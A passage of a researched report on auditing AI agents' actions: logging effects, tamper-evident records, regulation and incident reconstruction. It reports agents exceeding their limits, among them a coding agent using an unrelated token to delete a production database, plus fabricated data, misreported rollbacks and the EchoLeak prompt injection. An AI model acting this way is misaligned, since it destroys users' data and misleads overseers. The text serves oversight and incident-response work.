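A trace also contains the agent's description of what it did, which may influence a judge. When Setia and colleagues presented the same harmful action as authorized, the trace judge detected it in 1 of 6 runs, down from 4 of 6, while the state judge still detected it in all 6. The sample is too small to be conclusive. In LatentRiskBench, by contrast, a judge with the relevant approvals and sensitivity labels agreed closely with people, so a judge's reliability depends on the question and the records it gets.

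### Choices for a benchmark builder

Different benchmark designs can lead to very different conclusions about the same agents. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Some disagreement was likely because the benchmarks tested different risks, but a good rank on one is weak evidence of safety in general.

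A benchmark that compares an agent's writes with a permitted set needs a precise boundary, but including that boundary in the request can affect the result. Qu and colleagues tested this with pairs of requests that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code went beyond its task in 0.0% of runs when the request included this information and in 17.1% when it did not. Both figures are valid, but the first measures whether an agent follows explicit limits, and users often don't state their limits.

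The builder also has to decide whether to score useful work. In the shop tasks by Deng and colleagues, a program that never acted would have prevented all 100 rejected actions and completed none of the 100 approved ones. It would get a perfect score on a benchmark that measured only safety, as 24 of the 40 in the survey do. Real models show the same tradeoff. In SABench, a prompt telling three models to confirm risky writes first reduced unauthorized writes by 52% to 71% but also lowered the goal rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

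A builder can check for most bad choices before publishing any results:

| Choice | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|
| How to detect side effects | A correct run still passes after someone adds an extra write or repeats one |
| Which changes to permit | Human reviewers often disagree with the verdicts or with each other |
| What to tell the agent | Violations nearly disappear when the request lists the limits, and return when it doesn't |
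| Which tasks to include | Even a cautious scripted agent triggers the traps, or the published rate for dangerous tasks reads like an everyday rate |
| Which runs to count | The main result changes greatly when one group of tasks is left out |
| Whether to score useful work | An agent that does nothing gets the best safety score, and no other score reveals the problem |
| Whether to use a model as judge | The verdict changes with the judging model, or when the agent describes the same action differently |
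| Where and when to look | A planted change in an unchecked table, or a job scheduled for the next day, does not affect the score |

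## What to log, who writes it and how long to keep it

A company can't rerun last month's payments the way a benchmark builder can rerun a task after finding a gap in the scoring, so an audit of the company's agent depends on what someone recorded at the time. The tool trace is the easiest record to get because the agent's software already handles every call, but it leaves out much of what an auditor needs.

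### One action in two records

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to mark a supplier's latest invoice, number 4711, as paid. The agent's first call times out, so it tries again and gets a success message. A database trigger also adds a notification that nobody approved. Two days later, the accountant learns that the bank has returned the payment and sets the invoice back to pending.

| Field | Tool trace | Effect record |
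|---|---|---|
| Request | Two calls to mark an invoice as paid | The ID of the request behind the change |
| Approval and its version | Nothing, unless the approval went through a tool | The accountant's approval of this change to version 7 of the invoice |
| Resolved target | "Latest invoice from this supplier" | Invoice 4711 in the live database |
| State before | Only what the agent happened to look up | Invoice pending, no notification |
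| State after | Nothing | Invoice paid, one notification added |
| Service's response | A timeout, then a success | A success for each call, although the first response never arrived |
| Retry identifier | The same key on both calls | The same key, with one execution |
| Time | Calls sent at 9:14:02 and 9:14:32 | Change committed at 9:14:03 |
| Later corrections | Nothing, because the task had ended | Invoice back to pending on Wednesday, notification still there |

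The first call changed the invoice. When the second call arrived with the same key, the database returned the stored result. An auditor who had only the trace would probably conclude that the second call made the change.

The effect record combines the approval from the system that handled it with the states and commit time from the database. The request ID connects them. The record also needs the invoice's version so that an auditor can recognize a stale approval.

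Existing logs often lack these fields. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed earlier agent runs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

### Questions each record can answer

| Audit question | Tool trace | Effect record |
|---|---|---|
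| What did the agent read before it acted? | Yes | No, because reading usually changes nothing |
| Did the agent try anything that failed? | Yes | Usually not |
| Did someone approve this exact change? | Rarely | Yes |
| Did the right invoice change? | Only if the call or response identifies it | Yes |
| Did the retry cause a second change? | No | Yes |
| Did anything else change? | No | Yes, within the observation boundary |
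| Is the change still in place? | No | Yes, if the system keeps recording corrections |

An auditor therefore needs both, and even a very detailed log can record only calls. *Agent Audit Logs Need a Causal Commit Log, Not Just Tool Traces*, a post by the access-control company Permit.io, proposes 16 fields for each event. Its sample record, for an agent that approves an invoice, includes the person who delegated the task, the approval, the exact version of the policy and the ID of the event that caused this one. These fields are much better evidence of authorization than an ordinary trace. But the outcome field contains only "success", a status code and a short message, so an auditor could not tell from it what the invoice looked like before or after the approval, or whether a notification was sent.

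### Who writes the record

The agent should not write its own effect record. If it confuses invoice 4711 with invoice 4771, it will change 4771 and then report that 4711 is paid, because the same mistake affects both the action and the report. An attacker who has planted instructions in something the agent read may control the report too.

An audit is safest when different people or programs state the expected changes, record the actual ones and decide whether they match. For the invoice, the accountant states that only the status should change, the database's audit triggers record what did change, and a program compares the two, with a reviewer deciding unclear cases. If the agent could revise the expected changes afterwards, it could add the notification to them. If the reviewer also controlled what was recorded, they could get a clean result by leaving out the notification table.

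When the affected system provides no record, the agent harness is the next best source. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness writes every record to a store that the agent can't modify, since a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. But the harness has only the requests it sent and the responses it received, so its records can't replace one from the database.

An agent or attacker may also be able to influence what the harness records. In the replay study, one planted line of text caused a simple check of where data came from to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool's output to the call that produced it fixed this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from an incident at OpenAI contained recorded calls that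 did not match what had run, though the mismatches were all small in scale.

### Making later edits detectable

Somebody could also alter an accurate record later. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

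Here r_i is the i-th record, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone removes the notification from record 3, the record no longer matches its stored hash, h_3. If they also replace h_3, record 4 no longer matches h_4, and so on to the end of the chain.

A person who controls the whole store can change a record and recompute every later hash, or cut off the last few records. To detect this, an auditor needs a copy of a recent hash from somewhere else. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system, the Agent Flight Recorder, that can place such hashes on a public ledger. On synthetic data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records. Logging an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes.

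Nobody may edit an old record in such a chain, so a correction has to be a new record that refers to the old one. When the accountant resets the invoice on Wednesday, Monday's record stays as it was.

A hash chain can't prove that a record was true or complete when someone wrote it. An agent may act through a channel that nobody logs, or an attacker may flood the log with events. Shah and Kathrotia leave both problems open.

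### Following information between steps

An effect record can show that an agent changed the wrong invoice, but the cause may lie in an earlier session. Shah and Kathrotia therefore record each point where information moves between the agent's prompt, its session history, its long-term memory, the environment and other agents. They call these moves state transfers and distinguish eight kinds.

| Transfer | What can go wrong | What to record |
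|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent reads planted instructions | The content's source, trust label and hash |
| Context assembly, which loads rules and memories into the prompt | Nothing enforces a written rule | Hashes of what was loaded, and the control for each rule |
| Compaction, which shortens the history | The summary drops a user's restriction | Restrictions kept and dropped |
| Memory write | The agent stores an unverified claim | The claim's source, its writer and any verification |
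| Consolidation, which merges memories | A claim loses the limits on its use | Sources, authority label and revoked entries |
| Action | The agent causes an unauthorized side effect | Tool, arguments, time, approval and how often the agent has used it |
| Rollback | Part of the abandoned state survives | IDs of the restored snapshots, and effects that were already permanent |
| Delegation | A fault spreads to another agent | Task, data and permissions passed on, and the result |

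Several of these failures are common in tests. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction preserved only 17% of users' restrictions on average. In another, consolidation removed the limits on a claim's use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. A rollback can fail less visibly, because the server that runs the model may keep a cache of text it has processed. In 25 of 63 cases, cached leftovers from an abandoned step changed a later decision even though the step's text was no longer in the request.

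Each transfer record identifies what information went in and came out, so an auditor can trace an action backward. Suppose an agent pays an invoice its user had told it not to pay. The auditor can follow the action record to a stored memory, and the memory's record to a web page the agent read a week earlier. The compaction record from that session lists the user's instruction among the restrictions that were dropped.

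Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with planted faults, such as a replayed approval or an incomplete rollback. They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with OpenTelemetry-style records. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for monitoring software.

| Records available | Violations detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
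| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry-style | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| State transfers, checked by fixed rules | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, with model-based checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry-style records lacked lasting information about approvals, so approved actions often looked unauthorized. The links between inputs and outputs mattered most for finding the cause. Without them, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

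The researchers chose both the faults and the fields, so the test is good evidence that the fields help with those faults but weak evidence of how many real failures they would catch. The records also don't list the changes an action made, only the ID of a snapshot of the environment.

### What incident investigators need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work out what information would confirm or rule out each possible cause of an incident. The cause may be how developers built the system, the circumstances of the task, or how the agent handled the task. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools.

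EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. A record of the attack's effects might show which data had left, but not why Copilot followed the instructions. To find out why, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and a history of changes to Copilot's defenses. Even the written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

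Much of this information is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what should go into an incident report from what a company should keep for investigators who ask:

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, settings that aren't sensitive | Training and design documents, and a change log for each version |
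| Tools | Each tool's version, abilities and access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, is the item closest to a record of an action's effects, but the developer may not have it. For example, if an agent works in a browser, its logs may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to volunteer such details.

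### Law and standards in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some uses in hiring but would usually exclude an agent that moves meetings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, which reproduces the law's text, these systems must be able to automatically record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, throughout the system's lifetime. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include details such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

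The law therefore doesn't explicitly require a record of effects, or even of tool calls. A company could reasonably treat a harmful change in a database as a relevant event, but the text doesn't settle this. Technical standards might settle it, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline lists only one published standard for high-risk systems as of October 2026, and it covers quality management. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor human oversight. Better records of delegation and oversight would still not show what the agent's actions changed.

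The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Companies that supply the systems must keep logs for the same minimum period, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Organizations that use the systems must also report serious incidents immediately, which gives them a practical reason to record the effects of a system's actions.

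None of these duties applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

NIST, the US standards agency, is still developing its approach to AI agents. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* promotes industry-led standards and open protocols. The initiative began in early 2026 with a request for information on securing agents and a series of listening sessions, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST is also working on agents' identity and authorization, the subject of a blog series that includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). This work can help establish which agent acted and for whom, but auditors need other records to see what the agent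 changed.

The US guidance closest to this subject is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. Its ten practices include validating and securing monitors, and collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence. All ten are voluntary, so the guidance doesn't require a record of calls or effects.

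OpenTelemetry's conventions come closest to a shared format for tool traces. They define a span, a record of one operation, for each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the span to name the type of operation and recommends that it name the tool. The tool's arguments and results are optional and off by default, and there is no field for the state before or after the call. A default span for the accountant's request would therefore show that the agent had called an invoice tool and how long the call took, but not which invoice it changed. Developers can add fields to record effects, but the conventions don't require them to. The conventions were still in development in May 2026, according to the database company Greptime (2026), so the fields may change.

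### Storage, privacy and retention

Records of identifiers and hashes take up little space. The state-transfer records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with 1,000 transfers needs about half a megabyte. A company with a million such runs a day would collect about half a terabyte daily, or roughly 90 terabytes in six months. The full prompts, documents and database states need additional space. Screenshots take up the most, and 1,000 of them can need hundreds of megabytes or more.

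The full content also carries most of the privacy risk. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content separately and putting only a reference in the trace, so that a company can limit who reads the content. An engineer could then investigate a slow call without seeing a customer's bank details.

Identifiers can be sensitive too. An ordinary hash does little to protect an email address, since anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The company can still link these hashes to people, so they generally remain personal data under EU law.

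The retention period has to allow for effects that surface late. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. If Anthropic had kept its own test transcripts for only 30 days, it could not have found April's incident in July. If half of the remaining faults surfaced every 30 days, as in the earlier invented example, keeping logs for six months would cover about 98% of them. But an investigation takes time, and if a fault surfaced on the last day, its logs would be deleted before the auditor could examine them.

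Keeping everything for years would be expensive and hard to justify to the people in the records. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that a company extends when an incident needs investigation, and a longer period from the start for riskier agents, such as those that can make purchases. If an agent stores a claim from a session in long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia would keep the relevant part of that session for as long as the memory exists, because otherwise nobody could trace a later mistake to its source.

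A company can also delete the full content earlier than the small records that refer to it. The hash chain stays valid because it covers the content's hash, not the content. An auditor could no longer read the notification about invoice 4711, but if the supplier still had an exact copy, the auditor could check that copy against the hash.

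## Reconstructing what an agent did after an incident

After an incident, the people who respond have to find out what the agent changed while others press them to repair it. A hasty repair can destroy the evidence. On the coding platform Replit, for example, rolling a project back to an earlier checkpoint also discards the later conversation with the agent, according to documentation that The Stack quotes. Working in this order reduces the risk:

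1. Stop further changes.
2. Preserve the records.
3. Establish the last known good state.
4. List every difference from that state.
5. Attribute each difference to a cause.
6. Search for effects nobody has reported.
7. Notify the people affected.
8. Test the restoration.

The steps overlap in practice, and some people need to hear about the incident long before step 7. A deletion at the software company PocketOS shows what each step involves, although it isn't clear from public accounts whether the company followed all of them.

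### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The company's founder describes what happened in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

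When the agent ran into credentials that did not match, it looked for another way in and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent used the token to send Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems, a single request to delete a volume (a virtual disk). The volume contained the production database that the rental companies were using, and deleting it also deleted the database's backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

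On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their newer bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data after about two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane announced the recovery on April 27, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as apparently complete.

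Computing also reports a 30-hour outage. The number seems to come from Crane's post, which he wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. His customers were working again by then, but with large gaps in their data, so 30 hours is a rough measure of the disruption rather than the exact length of a complete outage.

### What the founder, the host and the agent each said

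Railway published its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The agent also produced an explanation when Crane asked for one.

| Question | Founder | Host | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent delete the volume? | It decided on its own to "fix" the mismatch this way | It misjudged what its task required | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging |
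| Why could the token do this? | Railway's tokens have no limits, and nothing warned him | Narrower tokens existed, but the choice was not obvious | No explanation |
| Why did nothing stop the request? | Railway asked for no confirmation | This route deleted immediately, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo | It should have asked first |
| What happened to the backups? | They were deleted with the volume | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies elsewhere | No explanation |

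Crane and Abdelwahab print the same request, so there is little doubt about what the agent sent. Crane is the better source on the task, the purpose of the token and the effect on customers, but he could not see inside Railway's storage and wrote his post before the recovery. His conclusion about the backups was reasonable, because Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but the recovery is strong evidence that at least one usable copy survived.

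Railway is the better source on its own storage, but it had a commercial interest in presenting the problem as solved, and its post promotes its products for agents. Its claim about tokens conflicts with Crane's less than it seems. Railway describes narrower tokens, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment. Crane also wanted limits by operation, so that a token for web domains could not delete a volume anywhere.

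### Why the confession is not evidence of cause

In its explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents the explanation as a confession, and many news reports quoted it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* was more careful and warned readers that some details came from the chatbot itself.

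A language model writes such an explanation after the event, using the text in its context. Here, that text included the safety rules, the deletion request and a question from a user who had just lost his database. Given that text, the model was likely to apologize for breaking the rules, whatever had caused the request. The model has no reliable record of how it arrived at its earlier output.

Programmers disagreed about whether it is useful to ask an agent why it did something in a Hacker News discussion of an earlier incident, copied on the site frontpage. One considered it pointless because the agent will only imitate how a person might answer. Another replied that the agent can at least read a long history faster than its user can. A third suggested an informal test in which the user inserts invented actions into the history and asks the model why it took them. In this programmer's experience,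 the model explains actions that never happened.

An investigator can use the agent's confession as a list of things to check. Cursor's settings would show whether the rules were in force. The tool trace would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before sending the request, and Railway's records would show whether staging and production shared the volume. None of these sources could confirm the agent's claim that it "guessed".

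Repeated trials would give better evidence of cause. PocketOS could run the same task many times in an isolated copy, with and without the credential mismatch. If the agent tried to delete the volume only when the mismatch was present, the mismatch probably contributed. It would not be the only cause, since the deletion also required a powerful token and a service that carried out the request immediately.

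### Stopping changes and preserving records

The first step is to pause the agent, but its credentials may still work and its scheduled jobs may still run. Replacing a credential does not always disable the old one. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) gives this warning about database passwords after an unrelated breach at Railway in October 2026. The responder should therefore disable the old token and confirm that a harmless request with it fails.

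Automatic cleanup also has to stop, because it may delete old logs and backups during the investigation. Deleted files often remain on the disk until something overwrites them, and on a personal computer even ordinary use can do that. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity reports that the agent wiped a hard drive and then, correctly, urged the user to stop using the computer.

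The agent should not attempt the repair itself. Vanlightly argues in *Remediation* that an agent that has lost track of a system's real state will base its repair on the same mistaken picture. The agent may also change files an investigator needs.

Before restoring anything, the responder should save the tool trace, the agent's settings and the model version, and ask the host to keep its request logs and any remaining copies of the data. Crane alerted Railway's managers within ten minutes, which mattered because only Railway could recover the volume. Restoring an old backup to a new volume is also safer than overwriting the damaged one, which may still contain recoverable data.

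### Establishing the last known good state

The last known good state is the most recent one that someone can show was free of the damage. For PocketOS, this was the state immediately before the deletion request, and Railway's log should give the exact time of that request. The newest copy PocketOS could reach was three months older.

A gradual change is harder to date, and the backups from before it may already have been deleted. Railway's *Backups* lists daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89. Suppose an agent starts entering wrong rental prices and somebody notices ten days later. All the daily backups now contain wrong prices. The newest clean weekly backup could be up to a week older than the first mistake, so restoring all of it would erase as much as 17 days of legitimate bookings. The company would do better to restore only the prices and keep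 the newer bookings.

### Listing every difference

The responder then compares the current state with the good one, counting what is missing as well as what is wrong. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a Cursor user describes asking the agent to rename many photos. A mistake in the agent's script gave them all the same name, so each photo overwrote the one before. Only one of about 883 files remained, while about 250 others in the folder were unharmed. Checking only that a renamed photo existed would have missed the loss, but counting the files would have revealed that the folder had shrunk from about 1,133 to 251.

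After the recovery, PocketOS had a second comparison to make, between the recovered database and the restored backup. The recovered database had no data after Friday afternoon, but the rental companies had kept working over the weekend with the restored backup. Neither version was complete. The table gives invented examples of what PocketOS might have had to reconcile.

| Record | Recovered database | Weekend database | Sensible choice |
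|---|---|---|---|
| Booking made in March | Original entry | Rebuilt from an email, with the wrong return date | Keep the original |
| Booking made on Saturday | Missing | Present | Copy it over |
| Booking made in January and canceled on Saturday | Active | Canceled | Keep the cancellation |
| Booking made in March and extended on Saturday | Original return date | Rebuilt with the new return date | Keep the original and add the extension |

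Simply switching back to the recovered database would lose the weekend's changes, and combining the two automatically could create duplicate bookings.

A list of differences should also include what survived. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covered the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, so the edit could not be restored, but the raw footage still existed and the producers could edit the season again.

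### Attributing each difference

The differences at PocketOS had several causes. The agent's request deleted the volume. The backups disappeared from view because Railway's software automatically passed the deletion on to them. The emergency repair used a three-month-old backup that lacked newer customers, but Stripe kept billing them. An investigator who blamed the agent equally for all three problems would miss two that people could fix separately.

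Attribution also depends on how far back the investigator traces the causes. Computing reports that many users on X also blamed PocketOS for giving important work to an agent that could reach real data from a test environment. That criticism and Crane's complaints about Cursor and Railway can both be valid.

The cause of the Swedish loss is still disputed. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the season. The broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both explanations could be partly right, for example if a person had given an agent more access than it needed. The server's logs could show whether the agent deleted the files, if it had its own account.

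Sometimes it is unclear even how an agent caused the damage. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move the files in one folder to a new folder. The command to create the new folder apparently failed, but the agent moved the files as if the folder existed, and Gupta could no longer find them.

In an analysis written with the help of AI, Gupta concluded that each file was renamed to the same name and overwrote the one before it. Readers on Hacker News disputed this. One pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name. Another noted that the last file should still have been there under the new name, but the folder listing did not contain it.

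Whoever is right, a read-back after the first command would have shown that the new folder did not exist, before the agent touched any files. To find out where the files went, someone would have to run the same commands on a copy of the folder, with the same versions of Windows and Gemini CLI.

### Searching for effects nobody has reported

An obvious loss can distract people from less visible changes. Railway says PocketOS's token gave access to everything in the account, so an investigator should look at every request made with the token since it was created, and check whether the agent had read any other credentials. Programs that depended on the database may also have failed over the weekend without anyone noticing. For example, Stripe could have sent a payment notice while there was no database to store it.

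The agent in the Replit incident of July 2025 deleted a live database. Less visibly, it also produced fake data and fake reports, according to the user, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) also mentions a database of 4,000 fictional people. Restoring the deleted records would not reveal which of the other records were invented. As in the incidents that outsiders discovered, the people running an agent may learn of its effects only after others do.

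Some reported effects never happened. In May 2026, a Railway customer complained that the platform's own agent had erased his production volume, as the agent had told him (danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's support bot replied that his screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", which meant the platform had never applied it. The status on the platform is better evidence than either the agent's message or the bot's, and checking whether the data is still on the volume would settle the matter.

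A precise number can also make a report seem better established than it is. In September 2026, a developer wrote that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* bases its account on the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted. The loss is plausible, since an agent with access to a project can delete its files quickly. But outsiders cannot check the number or the cause without a file listing from before the loss or a record of the commands.

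### Notifying the people affected

The rental companies using PocketOS needed to know about the missing bookings before their own customers arrived on Saturday, long before anybody could explain the cause. An early notice can be short, but it should state which data is missing, from what period, and what the recipient can do meanwhile. In this case, the rental companies could look for bookings in their own calendars and emails, which also gave PocketOS evidence for rebuilding its records.

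Later notices should correct the first one. Once Railway had recovered the data, a rental company needed to know which of its hand-rebuilt bookings to trust. Customers whom Stripe had billed while their accounts were missing also needed an explanation. If an effect can't be undone, for example because someone has already read a misdirected email, telling the people affected may be the only remedy.

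### Testing the restoration

Lemkin recovered his database with the rollback that the agent had called impossible. Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback covered database changes, and Replit's chief executive described a one-click restore in a report carried by Dhaka Stream. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt data that he could have recovered in minutes.

The opposite mistake is to trust a backup just because it exists. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted its production database, with no AI involved. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) describes how several of the company's backup systems then turned out to be unusable. GitLab recovered most of the data from a staging snapshot taken six hours earlier.

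A useful test restores the data to a separate environment and runs the application on it. Because a restored database may open without errors and still lack a week of reservations, PocketOS could compare each day's payments with Stripe's records and ask a few rental companies to check bookings they remember.

Railway now advises customers to keep three kinds of backup for production databases. One is an ordinary export, which the customer controls completely and can test easily. An export stored with another company would also survive if everything in the Railway account were deleted.

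The new safeguards need testing too. Railway has extended the 48-hour delay to deletions that programs request, and it now delays deleting the backups. A customer can test this by deleting a disposable volume through the same route and then restoring it. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours. If an agent deleted a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it could be restored only until 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

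### What incident collections can show

Collections of incidents are useful for learning how things go wrong. Even one well-documented case, such as PocketOS, is reason enough for other companies to check what their old tokens can do and where their backups are stored.

Individual entries can be unreliable, however. The OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports "significant data loss" but omits the recovery. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines Gupta's lost files with a separate security flaw that could let attackers steal data. The two problems have different causes and remedies, so counting them as one incident makes both harder to understand.

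The largest count comes from the security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed the results by hand, and kept 344 cases relevant to businesses. They report that in 188 of these, AI systems caused harm without an outside attacker.

The number 188 is inexact, because the same article elsewhere gives it as the number of cases that involved companies' production environments, which is a different criterion. The three categories of damage contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, or 218 in total, and the article doesn't explain how these relate to the 188. It also states that some of PocketOS's data was permanently lost, although Railway had announced the recovery a month earlier. It attributes an outage at Amazon to a coding agent, which Amazon disputes.

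Even a perfect count would not give a rate. If R is the number of reported cases, q the share of harmful runs that become public, and N the number of all runs, then the rate of harm is

$$\frac{R}{qN}.$$

Only R, the number of reports (188), is known. If 10% of harmful runs become public and companies ran their agents a billion times, about one run in 530,000 caused harm. If only 0.1% become public and there were ten million runs, the rate is about one in 53. The collection contains no evidence favoring either estimate.

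Probably only a small share of incidents becomes public, and that share surely differs by type of harm. Halamish and Tokarev expect that companies rarely disclose leaked secrets or excessive permissions. The programmer Herb Sutter regularly hears of agents deleting production data or ignoring instructions, across companies and industries (Sutter, in *Poll*). A deleted database is hard to overlook and makes a good story, but few people would report a slightly wrong price or an extra notification. Deletions are therefore unsurprisingly the largest group of damage in Cyera's collection, with 65 cases, but this doesn't show that they are the most common effect.

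The same caution applies to trends. Cyera counted only 27 cases from January to November 2025, but the number rose sharply from December. The company links the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. But more use would produce more incidents even if each run had become safer, and growing public interest would produce more reports.

Surveys reach some incidents that never become public, but they usually count organizations rather than incidents. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, received 445 responses in late 2025. The security vendor Zenity commissioned it and helped write the questions. Claw Times treats the survey's result, a 53% rate of agents exceeding their intended scope, as a baseline for the security of business agents. In such a figure, a company with one violation in a million actions counts the same as a company with one every day.

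## Deciding how much to check and how to respond

The people who responded to the PocketOS deletion spent days on a single action. A company whose agent takes 10,000 actions a month can't give each one that much attention, so it has to decide which actions to check, when to check them, and what to do when something is wrong.

### Matching the check to the action

A company has four basic options for each type of action: rely on the permission alone, check each action before it takes effect, audit every action's effects afterwards, or audit the effects of only a random sample.

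Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends more checking when the stakes are high, when an action is hard to reverse, and when the agent has broad abilities, such as choosing its own tools. For an audit, it also matters whether the company can observe the action's effect and how soon it appears. The table applies these criteria to some examples.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Can the company observe the effect? | When does it show? | Cost of a mistake | Check |
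|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the company's own calendar | Nothing to undo | Yes | Immediately | Very low | Permission alone |
| Labeling support tickets by topic | Yes | Yes | Within days | Cents per ticket | Sample |
| Marking an invoice as paid | Yes, until another program acts on it | Yes, with audit triggers | Immediately | Moderate | Audit of every change, the same day |
| Changing a payroll setting | Yes, until the payroll runs | Only partly before then | Up to a month later | High | Before commit, and an audit after the next payroll |
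| Charging a card | Partly, with a refund | Through the payment company | Minutes to weeks | The charge, plus fees and complaints | Before commit, then a comparison with the payment company's records |
| Emailing a client | No | Only that the email left | When the client reads it | Low to very high | Before commit |
| Deleting a production database | Only with a working backup | Yes | Immediately | Possibly the whole business | Approval of the exact deletion by a person |

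An audit comes too late if an effect can't be undone, and it can't find effects that can't be observed. Both are reasons to check an action before it is committed. Sampling suits frequent, minor mistakes that are easy to correct. If 1% of ticket labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error, but if one action in 10,000 is disastrous, a sample of the same size has only a 3% chance of including a disaster.

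Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar division for a coding agent. The agent can read and search files without further checks. It can also edit files inside the project without them, because the user can review those edits in version control, though this is less safe for files that Git doesn't track. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through a classifier, a model that can block them before they run.

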